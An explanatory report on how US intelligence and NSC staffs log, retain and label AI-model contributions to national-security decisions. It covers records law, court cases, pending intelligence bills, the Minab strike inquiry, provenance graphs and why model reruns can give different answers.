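# Logging, retention and labeling of AI contributions to national-security decisions

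## How does AI-written material reach a national-security decision, and why record it?

Intelligence analysts and policy staffs in the United States use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to summarize reporting, draft assessments and prepare options for senior officials. Logging, retention and labeling help track this use. Logging automatically records what people ask a model and what it returns. Retention keeps those records for a set time. Labeling tells readers that AI contributed to what they are reading. These practices draw on public-records law, intelligence agencies' sourcing rules and computer-system auditing, all of which developed when people wrote all the text themselves.

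The use of AI in national security is spreading quickly. In May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) spoke of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" and said that it would take "smart risks" because no risk-free approach exists. He added that "only people can decide which path to follow." It is hard to establish afterwards whether people did decide in a particular case without a record of what the AI contributed.

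### One paragraph's journey

Decision-makers delegate "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service, Martin writes in *AI and Expertise*, because they cannot attend another country's deliberations or watch its missile sites themselves. Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, and the article appears on the CIA's website. An analyst who uses a language model in turn delegates part of the reading and writing to it.

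A source abroad tells a CIA case officer that, according to a colleague, the general staff has discussed moving two air-defense batteries to a port if border talks fail. The case officer writes this up as raw reporting, which means it is one person's account that nobody has yet compared with anything else. The report joins a queue of sixty on the same country.

An analyst asks a model to summarize the queue. The request and the sixty attached reports form the prompt, and whatever the model returns is the output, whether or not the analyst uses it. One line of the output reads: "The general staff plans to move two air-defense batteries to the port." This line omits the colleague and the condition about the talks, and it changes "discussed" to "plans." Another AI system may have handled the report earlier, since Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, described the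 agency as already using AI to triage, translate and transcribe. When the model returns its summary, a properly equipped system writes a log, which is a time-ordered record of prompts, outputs and related events. For the moment, that log holds everything an investigator could want, including the original report and the faulty sentence.

The analyst then pastes the line into a draft in a word processor, where it looks the same as typed text. The log stays in the AI system, and the draft has no link to it. The analyst rewrites the sentence as "We assess that the country is preparing to reinforce the port," and by the next morning might struggle to say which part of the thought came from the model.

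Editors turn the draft into an analytic product, a finished assessment for readers outside the unit that wrote it. Its numbered endnote, which US intelligence rules call a source reference citation, correctly points to the case officer's report. But the endnote does not show the step where the error came in, so even a careful reader sees only a human source and an analyst's judgment.

The last step is a decision paper, the memorandum that gives an official the facts, the options and a recommendation. At the White House, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) writes these papers. In CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, Benjamin Jensen and Jose Macias complained around the 2024–25 presidential transition that this staff still relied on Word documents and PowerPoint attachments. They proposed that language models summarize past debates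 and help generate policy options. In the example, a staff member shortens the assessment to half a sentence, "with air defenses moving to the port," and a model suggests three responses. The shortened version drops the endnotes, so the official reads one page and takes as settled something that one foreigner heard from another.

Provenance is the documented history of a piece of text, covering what it drew on, what produced it and who changed it. Each stage in the example leaves a record of part of that history, but no single document contains all of it. A label is a notice that AI produced or substantially influenced some material, and it informs later readers only if it stays with the text as the text moves between documents. A label only on the model's summary would have reached just the analyst, who already knew that AI had produced it.

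### The CIA's AI-generated report

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking in Washington at an event hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group that works on technology competition with China. Accounts of what he disclosed differ. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says the agency used AI "to generate an intelligence report." Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report was produced "without human involvement," and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, uses the phrase "fully autonomous." SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* calls the report "AI-assisted," a term that could also describe much ordinary office work.

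Defense One's wording is the safest of these. Current models could plausibly produce a report without a human author, but it is harder to believe that no human was involved at all, since someone presumably chose the task and released the result.

The type of document is also uncertain. *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a Legal Tech Monitor blog post by someone who attended the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine arm. If so, the AI may have written up collected information for analysts, at the start of the path to a decision, rather than a finished assessment for policymakers. No other account of the speech confirms this, and the post's excited tone is a reason for caution.

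Defense One, Semafor and SCSP do not mention any label, log or other record for the CIA report. They also leave out its subject, its readers, the model used, and whether an officer checked the text against its sources. The intelligence agencies' AI directive already called for a notice to recipients, with exceptions for operations and security, so the CIA may have labeled the report or may have had grounds not to.

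Ellis's plans matter more than the single report. Semafor reported that the CIA intends to build AI "co-workers" into all of its analytic platforms within two years. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, according to Defense One, but it will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the front of an assessment, and many senior readers read little else. A tool that helps draft them therefore works on the document's most consequential sentences, whether or not drafting counts as thinking. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

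Machine-written intelligence reports have improved a lot since the first attempts. Years before ChatGPT, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, ran a public contest for them. The best entry, by a French programmer, looked good but did not make much sense, Breaking Defense recalled. Readers could tell that a machine had written it without needing a label.

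Building the co-worker into the platform could make record-keeping easier. If the model and the draft are in the same system, software can record which sentences the model supplied and what the analyst did with them. That could avoid the gap in the record that arose when the analyst in the example pasted a line from one program into another. But the agency has to ask for this feature when it buys the platform. Ratcliffe says the CIA made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, so it may already have made many of these choices.

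### Three reasons to keep a record

People who call for "a record of AI use" often mean different things by it, because they want the record for different purposes.

One purpose is to let readers judge how much to rely on the text. A deputy secretary with ten minutes to read needs a line or two on the page rather than a sixty-report prompt. That notice should state that a model summarized the reporting behind a judgment, and whether an analyst checked the summary against the originals. Translating, summarizing and drafting a judgment carry different risks, so the notice has to specify which of these the model did. It has to appear with the sentence it describes, including in every later document, for as long as people rely on that sentence. At the SCSP event, Wayne McCool, a recently retired CIA executive, argued that analysts should experiment broadly without exposing unrefined outputs to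 policymakers. That is sensible, but it assumes that someone handling the text later can still tell an unrefined output from a refined one.

Finding the cause of an error takes far more detail. Suppose the talks succeed, the batteries never move, and the official wants to know why the paper was wrong. The source may have lied, the model may have dropped the condition, or the analyst may have made the wording more certain. Each cause needs a different fix. If the model caused the error, other products may contain it too, and somebody has to find them. An investigator therefore needs the exact prompt with its attachments, the output, the model version and the successive drafts. Running the prompt again later is a poor substitute, because agencies replace models often and the same model can answer the same question differently. Analysts also have an interest in this record, because under the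 intelligence agencies' AI directive they remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI, and without a log they have little evidence to defend themselves.

Such detail may be needed long after a decision, because errors can take years to surface. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had reviewed hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed with its findings. The announcement concerned political bias and weak tradecraft, not AI, but reviews of AI-assisted work could come just as late. If a similar board examines 2026 assessments in 2036, neither the board nor the analysts whose work it is judging will be able to consult a log that the agency deleted after a year.

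The remaining purpose, history, requires less engineering detail but much longer retention. A historian of the port crisis would want to know what the official read, which options a model proposed, who asked for those options, and which ones the staff removed before sending the paper to the official. A request to shorten a paragraph can be deleted, but the rest should be kept permanently, because national-security papers often stay classified for decades and the people who could explain them die. The records also have a practical use. Jensen and Macias want to load old decision papers and summaries of NSC meetings into a model so that a new administration can learn from its predecessor's arguments. If models drafted part of those papers and nobody recorded which part, the next team will mistake machine suggestions for the considered views of earlier officials, and its own model will build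 on them.

Keeping everything forever would satisfy the investigator and the historian but would not help the deputy secretary, who never opens the log. It would also require more storage and create security risks. It might make analysts less candid, since they may stop asking half-formed questions if they expect those questions to be kept permanently.

### The rules, and which of them still stand

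In the United States, these purposes fall under several regimes. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to manage recorded information that has value as evidence or information. Some prompts and AI drafts will meet that test, but not all. The Presidential Records Act covers the president and the president's close staff, including the NSC's decision papers. Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs), issued by the Director of National Intelligence, bind the intelligence agencies. ICD 203 sets standards for analysis, ICD 206 sets the sourcing rules behind those numbered endnotes, and ICD 505 governs AI. The sentence about the port moves from one regime to another when it goes from the CIA to the White House. ICD 505 does not cover an NSC staff member who uses a model to draft options.

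ICD 505 addresses the subject most directly, but its standing is the least settled. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed it on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. The directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to be able to audit their AI and to maintain traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable." It also requires them to track "AI provenance" through a central registry, but the term refers to the history of the model, not of the text it produces. It sets no period for keeping prompts or outputs. Most of it does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everybody else. ODNI later made a technical amendment to reflect the new president's orders ending diversity programs, but left the rest in place, including references to the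 previous president's AI policy.

Those references have become a problem. ICD 505 describes itself as advancing NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). Biden issued it on October 24, 2024, together with a companion framework on AI governance and risk management. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance." The new memorandum does not list that guidance, but it almost certainly includes the 2024 framework, which was issued as a companion to NSM-25.

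ICD 505 probably remains in force, although one could argue that it lapsed with NSM-25 because a directive written to advance that memorandum is guidance associated with it. ODNI issued ICD 505 under the National Security Act, a 2022 intelligence authorization law and a standing executive order, and did not list NSM-25 among its authorities. Congress separately requires the Director of National Intelligence to keep AI policies for the intelligence agencies up to date, including rules on documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. NSPM-11 also requires agency heads to update their existing policies, which would be odd if it had just abolished them. The Federation of American Scientists marks rescinded directives in its public list and has not marked ICD 505, though the list may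 be out of date.

The surviving directive is incomplete because its sections on impact assessments and risk management take their content from NSM-25 and the 2024 framework, which are no longer in force. Its provisions on notice to recipients, audits and traceability do not depend on those documents.

These rules may soon change. NSPM-11 gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. The intelligence agencies must then align their own rules with that policy and review them every year. It is unclear whether ODNI has already revised ICD 505 under that order. In March 2026, ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* described a policy framework, governance and standards for AI as under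 development, but it is also unclear what became of that effort. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) presented it as a way to speed up adoption, chiefly for cybersecurity and other technical tools, so even a finished version might have included little about who drafted a paragraph. Tulsi Gabbard, who announced the effort, no longer runs ODNI. Jay Clayton now runs it, and in October 2026 he also took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The official responsible for ICD 505 now also has a large say in the administration's wider AI policy.

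## Who can make officials keep these records, and who can see them?

In the port example, the paper that the official reads and the prompts behind its three options both come from the NSC staff. The staff works under the Presidential Records Act, which is much harder to enforce than the Federal Records Act, the law that binds agencies such as the CIA and the Pentagon. In a crisis the NSC staff prepares many of the option papers and meeting summaries, so AI-drafted text tends to lose legal protection as it gets closer to the decision. A long lawsuit over email established which records fall under each law.

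### The Armstrong cases

In the 1980s the NSC staff used PROFS, an early IBM email system. Oliver North and John Poindexter, the NSC officials at the center of the Iran-Contra affair, deleted thousands of messages, but investigators recovered many of them from backup tapes. On January 19, 1989, the last full day of the Reagan presidency, the journalist Scott Armstrong and the National Security Archive, a private research group, sued to stop the White House from erasing such tapes.

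The government answered that it had instructed staff to print and file any email that counted as a record. It argued that the electronic version was therefore only an extra copy, which the law does not require agencies to keep. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in August 1993. A printout reproduced the message but often left out who had received it and when, because the system stored distribution lists and receipts separately. An investigator would need that information to establish which officials knew something and when. The court called the printouts "dismembered documents." It also faulted the agencies for never checking whether employees sorted their email correctly.

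An analyst who pastes a model's sentence into a draft does much the same thing as a staff member who printed an email in 1986. The words survive in the new document, but the related data stays in a system that may erase it. For an AI output, that data includes the prompt, the attached reports, the user's name, the time and the model version. In the port example, the finished assessment shows that somebody thought the batteries were moving, but only the log shows that the model's summary left out a condition in the original report.

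The 1993 ruling helps with AI only where the prompt or output is itself a federal record. Even then, a court might accept a sender's name as part of a message more readily than a model's version number or a vendor's standing instructions to the model. Agencies also have some freedom over format. In *Public Citizen v. Carlin* (1999), the same court let them delete the electronic originals of email and word-processing files after copying them into a proper recordkeeping system. By that logic, an agency could export its AI logs and wipe the original system, provided the export preserved the context. It probably could not save only the finished memo as the record of the exchange and let the names and times expire.

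The Armstrong plaintiffs then lost on the larger question of whether the NSC is an agency. The NSC had for years treated some of its files as agency records and answered public requests for them, but in 1994 the Clinton White House declared that the council was not an agency. In August 1996 the D.C. Circuit agreed, by two votes to one. The majority considered how close the NSC is to the president, how firm its structure is, and how much authority the president has delegated to it. The council was structured like an agency, but the president chairs it, and the majority found that its staff had no substantial power to act independently. Judge David Tatel dissented, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

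The rule about metadata arose from the NSC's email, but after 1996 it no longer applied to the NSC. The Presidential Records Act does not explicitly include an equivalent rule, and no appeals court appears to have extended the 1993 reasoning to that Act. Some of the records still fall under the stronger law, since a copy of an NSC paper that the Pentagon receives and acts on can be a federal record in the Pentagon's files. However, that copy contains the finished text without the prompts.

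### A law the White House says it can ignore

Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978 to prevent a repeat of an agreement Richard Nixon had reached with the government soon after resigning in 1974, which would eventually have allowed the Oval Office tapes to be destroyed. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) sets out what the law requires. The official records of a president and the president's staff belong to the United States. During the term, the president must ensure that deliberations and decisions are "adequately documented" and that staff preserve the resulting records. The president has exclusive control over access until the term ends, but may destroy records only in narrow circumstances. The National Archives then takes custody.

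If a model proposes an option and staff cut it before the paper reaches the official, that option is part of a deliberation, so on a fair reading these duties cover it. But the duties are hard to enforce against a White House. The Act carries no penalty of its own. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, gives an opinion on proposed destruction but cannot veto it. In an earlier round of the Armstrong case, in 1991, the D.C. Circuit held that courts could not review a president's compliance. Two years later it allowed a limited exception for White House guidelines that wrongly classify agency records as presidential ones. In 2019 it rejected a suit by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, over White House staff's use of message-deleting apps.

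On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch customarily treats as binding, concluded that the whole Act is unconstitutional and that "the President need not further comply with its dictates." According to the complaint that Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) and CREW filed that month, the White House had already reached this conclusion and asked for an opinion that supported it.

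Presidents owned their papers until the 1970s and Congress left them alone, which the Office takes as a sign that Congress never had the power to interfere. It also finds no constitutional basis for the Act, which it regards as a way for Congress to expand its power at the president's expense. The main obstacle to this argument is a 1977 Supreme Court ruling that upheld a similar law on Nixon's papers. The Office answers that the earlier law dealt with one set of materials in extraordinary circumstances, and that the Court decided the case wrongly anyway.

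The Congressional Research Service replies that the Supreme Court said explicitly in 1977 that Congress could protect such papers. It adds that the Office never addressed the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for property belonging to the United States, which may be the strongest basis for the Act. It also points out that the Act gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records. The Act's one provision on congressional access covers a former president's records and remains subject to executive privilege. If a court struck that provision down, a severability clause should save the rest of the Act. This last reply is the most useful for AI logs, because a duty to keep them could survive the loss of a right to see them. Christopher Fonzone adds in Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* that almost nobody had questioned the law in print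 before the opinion.

The American Historical Association and the watchdog group American Oversight sued the president, the vice president and several close advisers on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump White House Hit With Suit Over Preserving Official Records* (2026). On May 20, Judge John Bates issued a preliminary injunction ordering most staff in the Executive Office of the President to comply with the Presidential Records Act from May 26. He held that the Act was "likely constitutional" and found a substantial risk that the White House was not preserving covered records. The Standing, an anonymous online tracker, reports the ruling in *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026).

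The government appealed. In August, former archivists, lawmakers and national-security veterans filed briefs supporting the injunction, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). The D.C. Circuit heard the case on October 16, and its judges "hounded" the administration's lawyer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) also describes a hard hearing for the government. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and tough questions don't reliably predict a ruling. The case could still go to the Supreme Court (Johnson, *Do Americans own the president's papers*, 2026). If the government wins there, the prompts behind an NSC decision paper would be Donald Trump's own property.

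The injunction suggests that courts can act when a White House announces that it is free to ignore the law. It is less clear whether they could act if a White House had an acceptable written policy but quietly let its AI tools delete everything after thirty days.

### The Signal messages

Outsiders can do more in court under the Federal Records Act, but their options are limited. When an agency head learns that someone has unlawfully removed or destroyed records, or is about to, the agency head must tell the Archivist and, with the Archivist's help, ask the attorney general to act. A private group cannot sue to block a particular deletion or recover a particular document. The Supreme Court ruled out most such suits in 1980, in a case about Henry Kissinger's telephone notes. A group can argue that an agency's recordkeeping rules are inadequate, which is how Armstrong won in 1993. It can also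 ask a court to order the agency head and the Archivist to go to the attorney general when they know of a loss and have done nothing.

The dispute over officials' Signal messages tested how effective that is. On March 24, 2025, Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, disclosed that Michael Waltz, then the national security adviser, had accidentally added him to a group chat on the messaging app Signal. Senior officials in the chat discussed imminent strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. Waltz had set messages to disappear after a fixed time. The chat fell under both records laws because it included Waltz, who worked in the White House, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and CIA director Ratcliffe, who ran agencies.

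American Oversight sued the agency heads the next day, and Judge James Boasberg soon ordered them to preserve what they had. The CIA had very little to preserve. An agency official told the court that a screenshot from Ratcliffe's account showed the chat's name and some changes to its settings, but none of the substantive messages. The PROFS printouts had the opposite gap, since they kept the text of messages but not the data around it.

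In June 2025 Boasberg granted part of what American Oversight wanted. He declined to order a search for messages the app had already erased, because nothing suggested that anyone could recover them. For messages still at risk, he required officials to alert the acting Archivist, as the statute provides, so that the attorney general could step in. The acting Archivist was Marco Rubio, who was also secretary of state and had been in the chat.

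A court can therefore make officials ask for help with records that still exist, once someone outside has found out about them. Goldberg was in the chat by accident, and AI prompts have no equivalent witness. If a model's settings erase conversations after a month, a lawsuit in the second month will usually be too late, so whether the records survive depends largely on the settings an administrator chooses when setting up the system. The National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Records Management Contacts* (2026), an annual reminder to agencies about their duties, referred them to its guidance on third-party messaging apps but did not mention AI.

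### Congress, inspectors general and the public

Congress has the best legal claim to see an intelligence agency's AI logs. The National Security Act requires the agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," and a committee can subpoena what it does not receive. In practice, access depends largely on negotiation, and a committee first has to know that a log exists. The committees have no comparable claim to the NSC's logs. They can ask for them, but a president can invoke executive privilege, and the committees may have no quick way to contest it.

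Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, are better placed to read a large log because they have a legal right to see their agency's records and their staff hold security clearances. The CIA director can stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect vital national-security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees. No inspector general covers the NSC.

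Their access is less useful when the records are incomplete, as the Pentagon's inspector general found when investigating the Signal chat. Hegseth supplied only part of the conversation because the app had deleted much of the rest, and the investigators relied on the version that The Atlantic had published. Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the intelligence community, wants law-enforcement powers. He argued in a statement, reported in Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, that an office with such powers could have "preserved evidence" in earlier intelligence scandals.

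Members of the public can ask for agency records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and a log that qualifies as an agency record is open to request like any other. Getting it is another matter, because several exemptions fit AI logs closely:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and a prompt with sixty intelligence reports attached is almost certainly classified.
- Exemption 3 covers material that another statute protects, including intelligence sources and methods. A separate law lets the CIA leave many of its operational files unsearched.
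- Exemption 5 protects an agency's internal deliberations before a decision. A request to draft three options is about as deliberative as a document can be. For this kind of material, the protection ends when the record is 25 years old.

An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. It must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so a requester might obtain dates, model names or usage counts even if the text stays secret.

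FOIA does not cover NSC records while the president is in office. The Congressional Research Service puts the earliest public access to presidential records at five years after the presidency ends, and a president can restrict certain categories, including classified material and confidential advice, for up to twelve. If the present term ends on schedule, nobody outside government could request this year's NSC AI prompts before January 2034, and the restrictions could last until January 2041. After that, former and sitting presidents can still claim privilege.

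Requests for chatbot histories have succeeded elsewhere. In March 2025, New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. Later that year, reporters used Washington state's public-records law to get thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from the cities of Everett and Bellingham.

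These releases show that a public body can find, review and publish an official's prompts. They are little evidence of how an intelligence agency would respond to a similar request. Britain's freedom of information law does not apply to its intelligence services, and it gives an absolute exemption to information that other departments receive from them. There seems to have been no comparable release of a US national-security official's prompts.

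### The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills

Congress could change what agencies have to record. The most detailed proposals are in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill the committee sent to the full Senate on May 20.

The bill's firmest duty is in Section 706, which would require the Director of National Intelligence to establish, within 60 days of enactment, a policy for labeling AI outputs used to develop intelligence that could help with lethal targeting. The label would have to state that AI was used, the system or model, the task it performed, and whom to contact with questions. It would also have to remain "prominent and visible to any person who subsequently interacts with that data," regardless of their organization.

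This is close to the notice the deputy secretary needed, and it deals directly with labels that are lost as text moves. Its scope is also wider than it first appears. Intelligence about air-defense batteries moving to a port "could reasonably be judged useful" to someone planning a strike, so the summary in the port example might need a label. But the label only has to stay visible on "a system of the intelligence community," so the duty ends once the text goes into an NSC paper or onto a military network outside the intelligence agencies. The section also doesn't require anyone to keep the prompt.

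As written, the section covers only AI outputs connected with lethal targeting, and it covers military users only when they are on an intelligence system. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, describes it more broadly in *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, which says the amendment would ensure that "all outputs from an AI system" carry a mark visible to all users, including military personnel.

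For everything else, the bill requires a study. Under section 703, the intelligence community's chief AI officer "shall examine whether" the agencies should identify intelligence that AI has "generated or materially modified," and how to preserve that information through the intelligence process. The new paragraph sets no deadline. The question is also odd, because the agencies' own AI directive already calls for a notice to recipients. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the study slightly differently, as a review of the agencies' labeling policies, which makes more sense.

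Section 703 also covers logging, but only for AI agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions themselves. The director would have to "consider" establishing "policies and procedures to log any actions, as well as associated inputs" when an agent acts on intelligence information, but would not have to adopt them. A related review, due within a year, would examine whether the agencies can trace each action to the cleared person the agent was working for. The definition excludes any system that "solely generates informational or advisory output for a human operator." It therefore excludes a chatbot that summarizes whatever an analyst pastes into it, but probably includes an AI co-worker that searches the agency's databases and files the results.

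The committee would get more information than the public. Section 705 would require classified reports every 180 days on new uses of AI that the agencies are considering. Section 702 would order a review of AI in lethal targeting, including an analysis of how advanced models could cause errors. The analysis would "identify the specific point and cause of error." The report on the review would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed. Section 701 would exempt information from public disclosure if AI companies share it with the government under a new program on foreign threats to AI systems.

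The House bill, which the House Intelligence Committee passed on July 20, has less on records. The committee's summary (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) lists more money for advanced models, a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, and the law-enforcement powers that Fox wants, but no duty to log or label AI-written intelligence. The proposed officer could still affect labeling, because the Senate bill assigns its labeling study to that position. Federal News Network reports that the post does not exist in statute and that it is unclear whether anyone now fills it.

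Neither committee's bill became law on its own. On December 8, 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the annual defense bill (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*), the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Division F of that text is a new version of the intelligence act. The duties in the Senate committee's bill will bind the agencies only if Division F includes them and the defense bill becomes law.

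### The school in Minab

The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows why people want such records. It killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The magazine also reports that American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry, so the public had no official account of what AI contributed to the strike, if anything.

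Press accounts citing US officials blame the strike on old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much trust in AI. These explanations are compatible, but they point to different failures. An out-of-date entry in a target database, for example, can mislead a careful human as easily as a model. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this one, according to The Next Web.

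Amodei's answer is a reason not to rely on the vendor for the record, since a company whose model runs inside a customer's classified system may never see the prompts. To choose between the explanations, an investigator would need to know how old the data on the school was, what Maven displayed, where the warnings went, who approved the target and how long that person spent on it. A label of the kind in section 706 would have identified the model and its task but included none of this information.

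The Pentagon is a federal agency, so the Federal Records Act applies to its targeting records. Its inspector general and the congressional committees can ask for them. There is no public information on whether Maven kept enough detail to reconstruct the decision.

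## What must a log contain to show what the AI contributed?

Reconstructing one exchange with a model takes about ten pieces of information, and most of them exist only in the system that ran the model. The table shows them for the port example, in which a model's summary changed "discussed" to "plans" and dropped the condition about the border talks.

| Field | What it holds | What an investigator loses without it |
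|---|---|---|
| User | The analyst's account, and any program acting for the analyst | Who asked, and who could have caught the error |
| Time | When the prompt arrived and when the output came back | Whether a correction from the field was already available |
| Prompt | The request and the sixty attached reports | Whether the condition was in the text the model received |
| System instructions | Standing text that the agency or vendor puts ahead of every prompt | Why every summary on the platform has the same flaw |
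| Retrieved documents | Anything the software fetched by itself, such as last month's assessment of the port | Whether "plans" came from an older document |
| Model version | The exact build, as well as the product name | Which other products may contain the same error |
| Settings | Randomness, length limits, filters | Whether a length limit squeezed the condition out |
| Tool calls | Each search or database query the model ran, with the results | Where a fact came from if no attached report contains it |
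| Output | Everything the model returned | Whether the model or the analyst wrote "plans" |
| Human edits | Each later change and who made it | Who turned "plans" into "We assess" |

A log should include the system instructions, which are easy to overlook because users rarely see them. An agency might give its model a harmless-looking instruction to be concise and avoid hedging, and this could cause the model to leave the conditions out of every summary on the platform. An investigator who had only the analyst's prompt would blame the analyst or the model, and the instruction would stay in place.

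The log also has to keep outputs that nobody used. An analyst who asks for the same summary three times and pastes the boldest version has made an analytic choice, and a log that holds only the pasted version doesn't show that choice.

Human edits are the hardest field to capture, since people usually make them in another program. Word processors can track changes, but people routinely accept them all before sending a draft on, which erases the history.

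### Following a sentence back to its source

Even a complete log of the exchange doesn't connect the exchange to the decision paper. To make that connection, software has to record how each piece of text came from an earlier one. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such records. PROV describes a history with three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a report or a sentence. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as summarizing. An agent is the person, organization or software responsible for an activity.

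Named links join the items into a graph. An activity "used" one entity, and a new entity "wasGeneratedBy" that activity. Starting from the official's page, the graph for the port example runs backwards like this:

1. An NSC staff member's shortening generated the clause "with air defenses moving to the port." It used a sentence in the CIA's assessment.
2. The analyst's rewriting generated that sentence, "We assess that the country is preparing to reinforce the port." It used a line of the model's output.
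3. The model's summarizing, on the analyst's behalf, generated that line. It used the prompt, the system instructions and the sixty reports.
4. The case officer's writing generated one of those reports, which contains the missing condition.

Anyone who can follow these links will find the error at the third step. If a model version turns out to drop conditions, an agency can also follow the links forwards to find every sentence derived from its outputs and check those first.

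The graph is weak at that same third step because it records that the model used sixty reports, but not which of them the line came from. The agency can ask the model to cite a report for each sentence, but the citation could also be wrong, so someone has to check it against the report.

Ordinary copying and pasting can break the link between an AI output and the document that uses it. The link survives only if the platform attaches an identifier to the text and the next program keeps it. An analyst who retypes the text breaks the link, and one who reads the output and then writes from memory never creates it. Software cannot record that kind of influence, although the log would at least show that the analyst had seen the output.

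Moving the text to the White House breaks the graph again unless the CIA and the NSC agree on a format. The CIA could pass on only an identifier for each sentence and keep the prompts in its own system. An investigator with access to both sets of records could then join the two halves of the graph.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Sending a model the same prompt again can fail to show whether it caused an error, even if the log contains every field in the table.

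A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The software might pick "plans" in one run of the port prompt and "discussed" in the next, and everything after that word could differ too.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses each token. At zero it always takes the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time but often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens,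 New York" and eight said "New York City."

The cause was how busy the server was. It handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to remove that effect, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly. An agency that runs a model on its own servers could therefore make exact reruns possible if it planned for them and accepted the delay.

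Exact reruns also require the same model, but vendors retire old versions and can change the model behind a product without changing its name. In the intelligence agencies' AI directive, ODNI requires an agency to give the intelligence community's chief AI officer 30 days' notice of an expected change to its AI if the change could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade an assigned function. The directive does not require anyone to keep the old version.

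If the model searched a database of reporting, that database will also have changed by the time of an inquiry. It will have grown, and someone may have withdrawn the case officer's report. A log of the search terms alone would then be of little use, so the log needs to contain the documents as the model received them, or a pointer to copies that nobody can edit.

A rerun is still useful as a statistical test. If an investigator runs the port prompt 100 times and the condition disappears from 70 of the summaries, the fault is systematic and other products probably contain it. If it disappears from only one, the analyst happened to get a rare error. But the logged output is the only evidence of what the analyst saw.

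### What the model's written reasoning is worth

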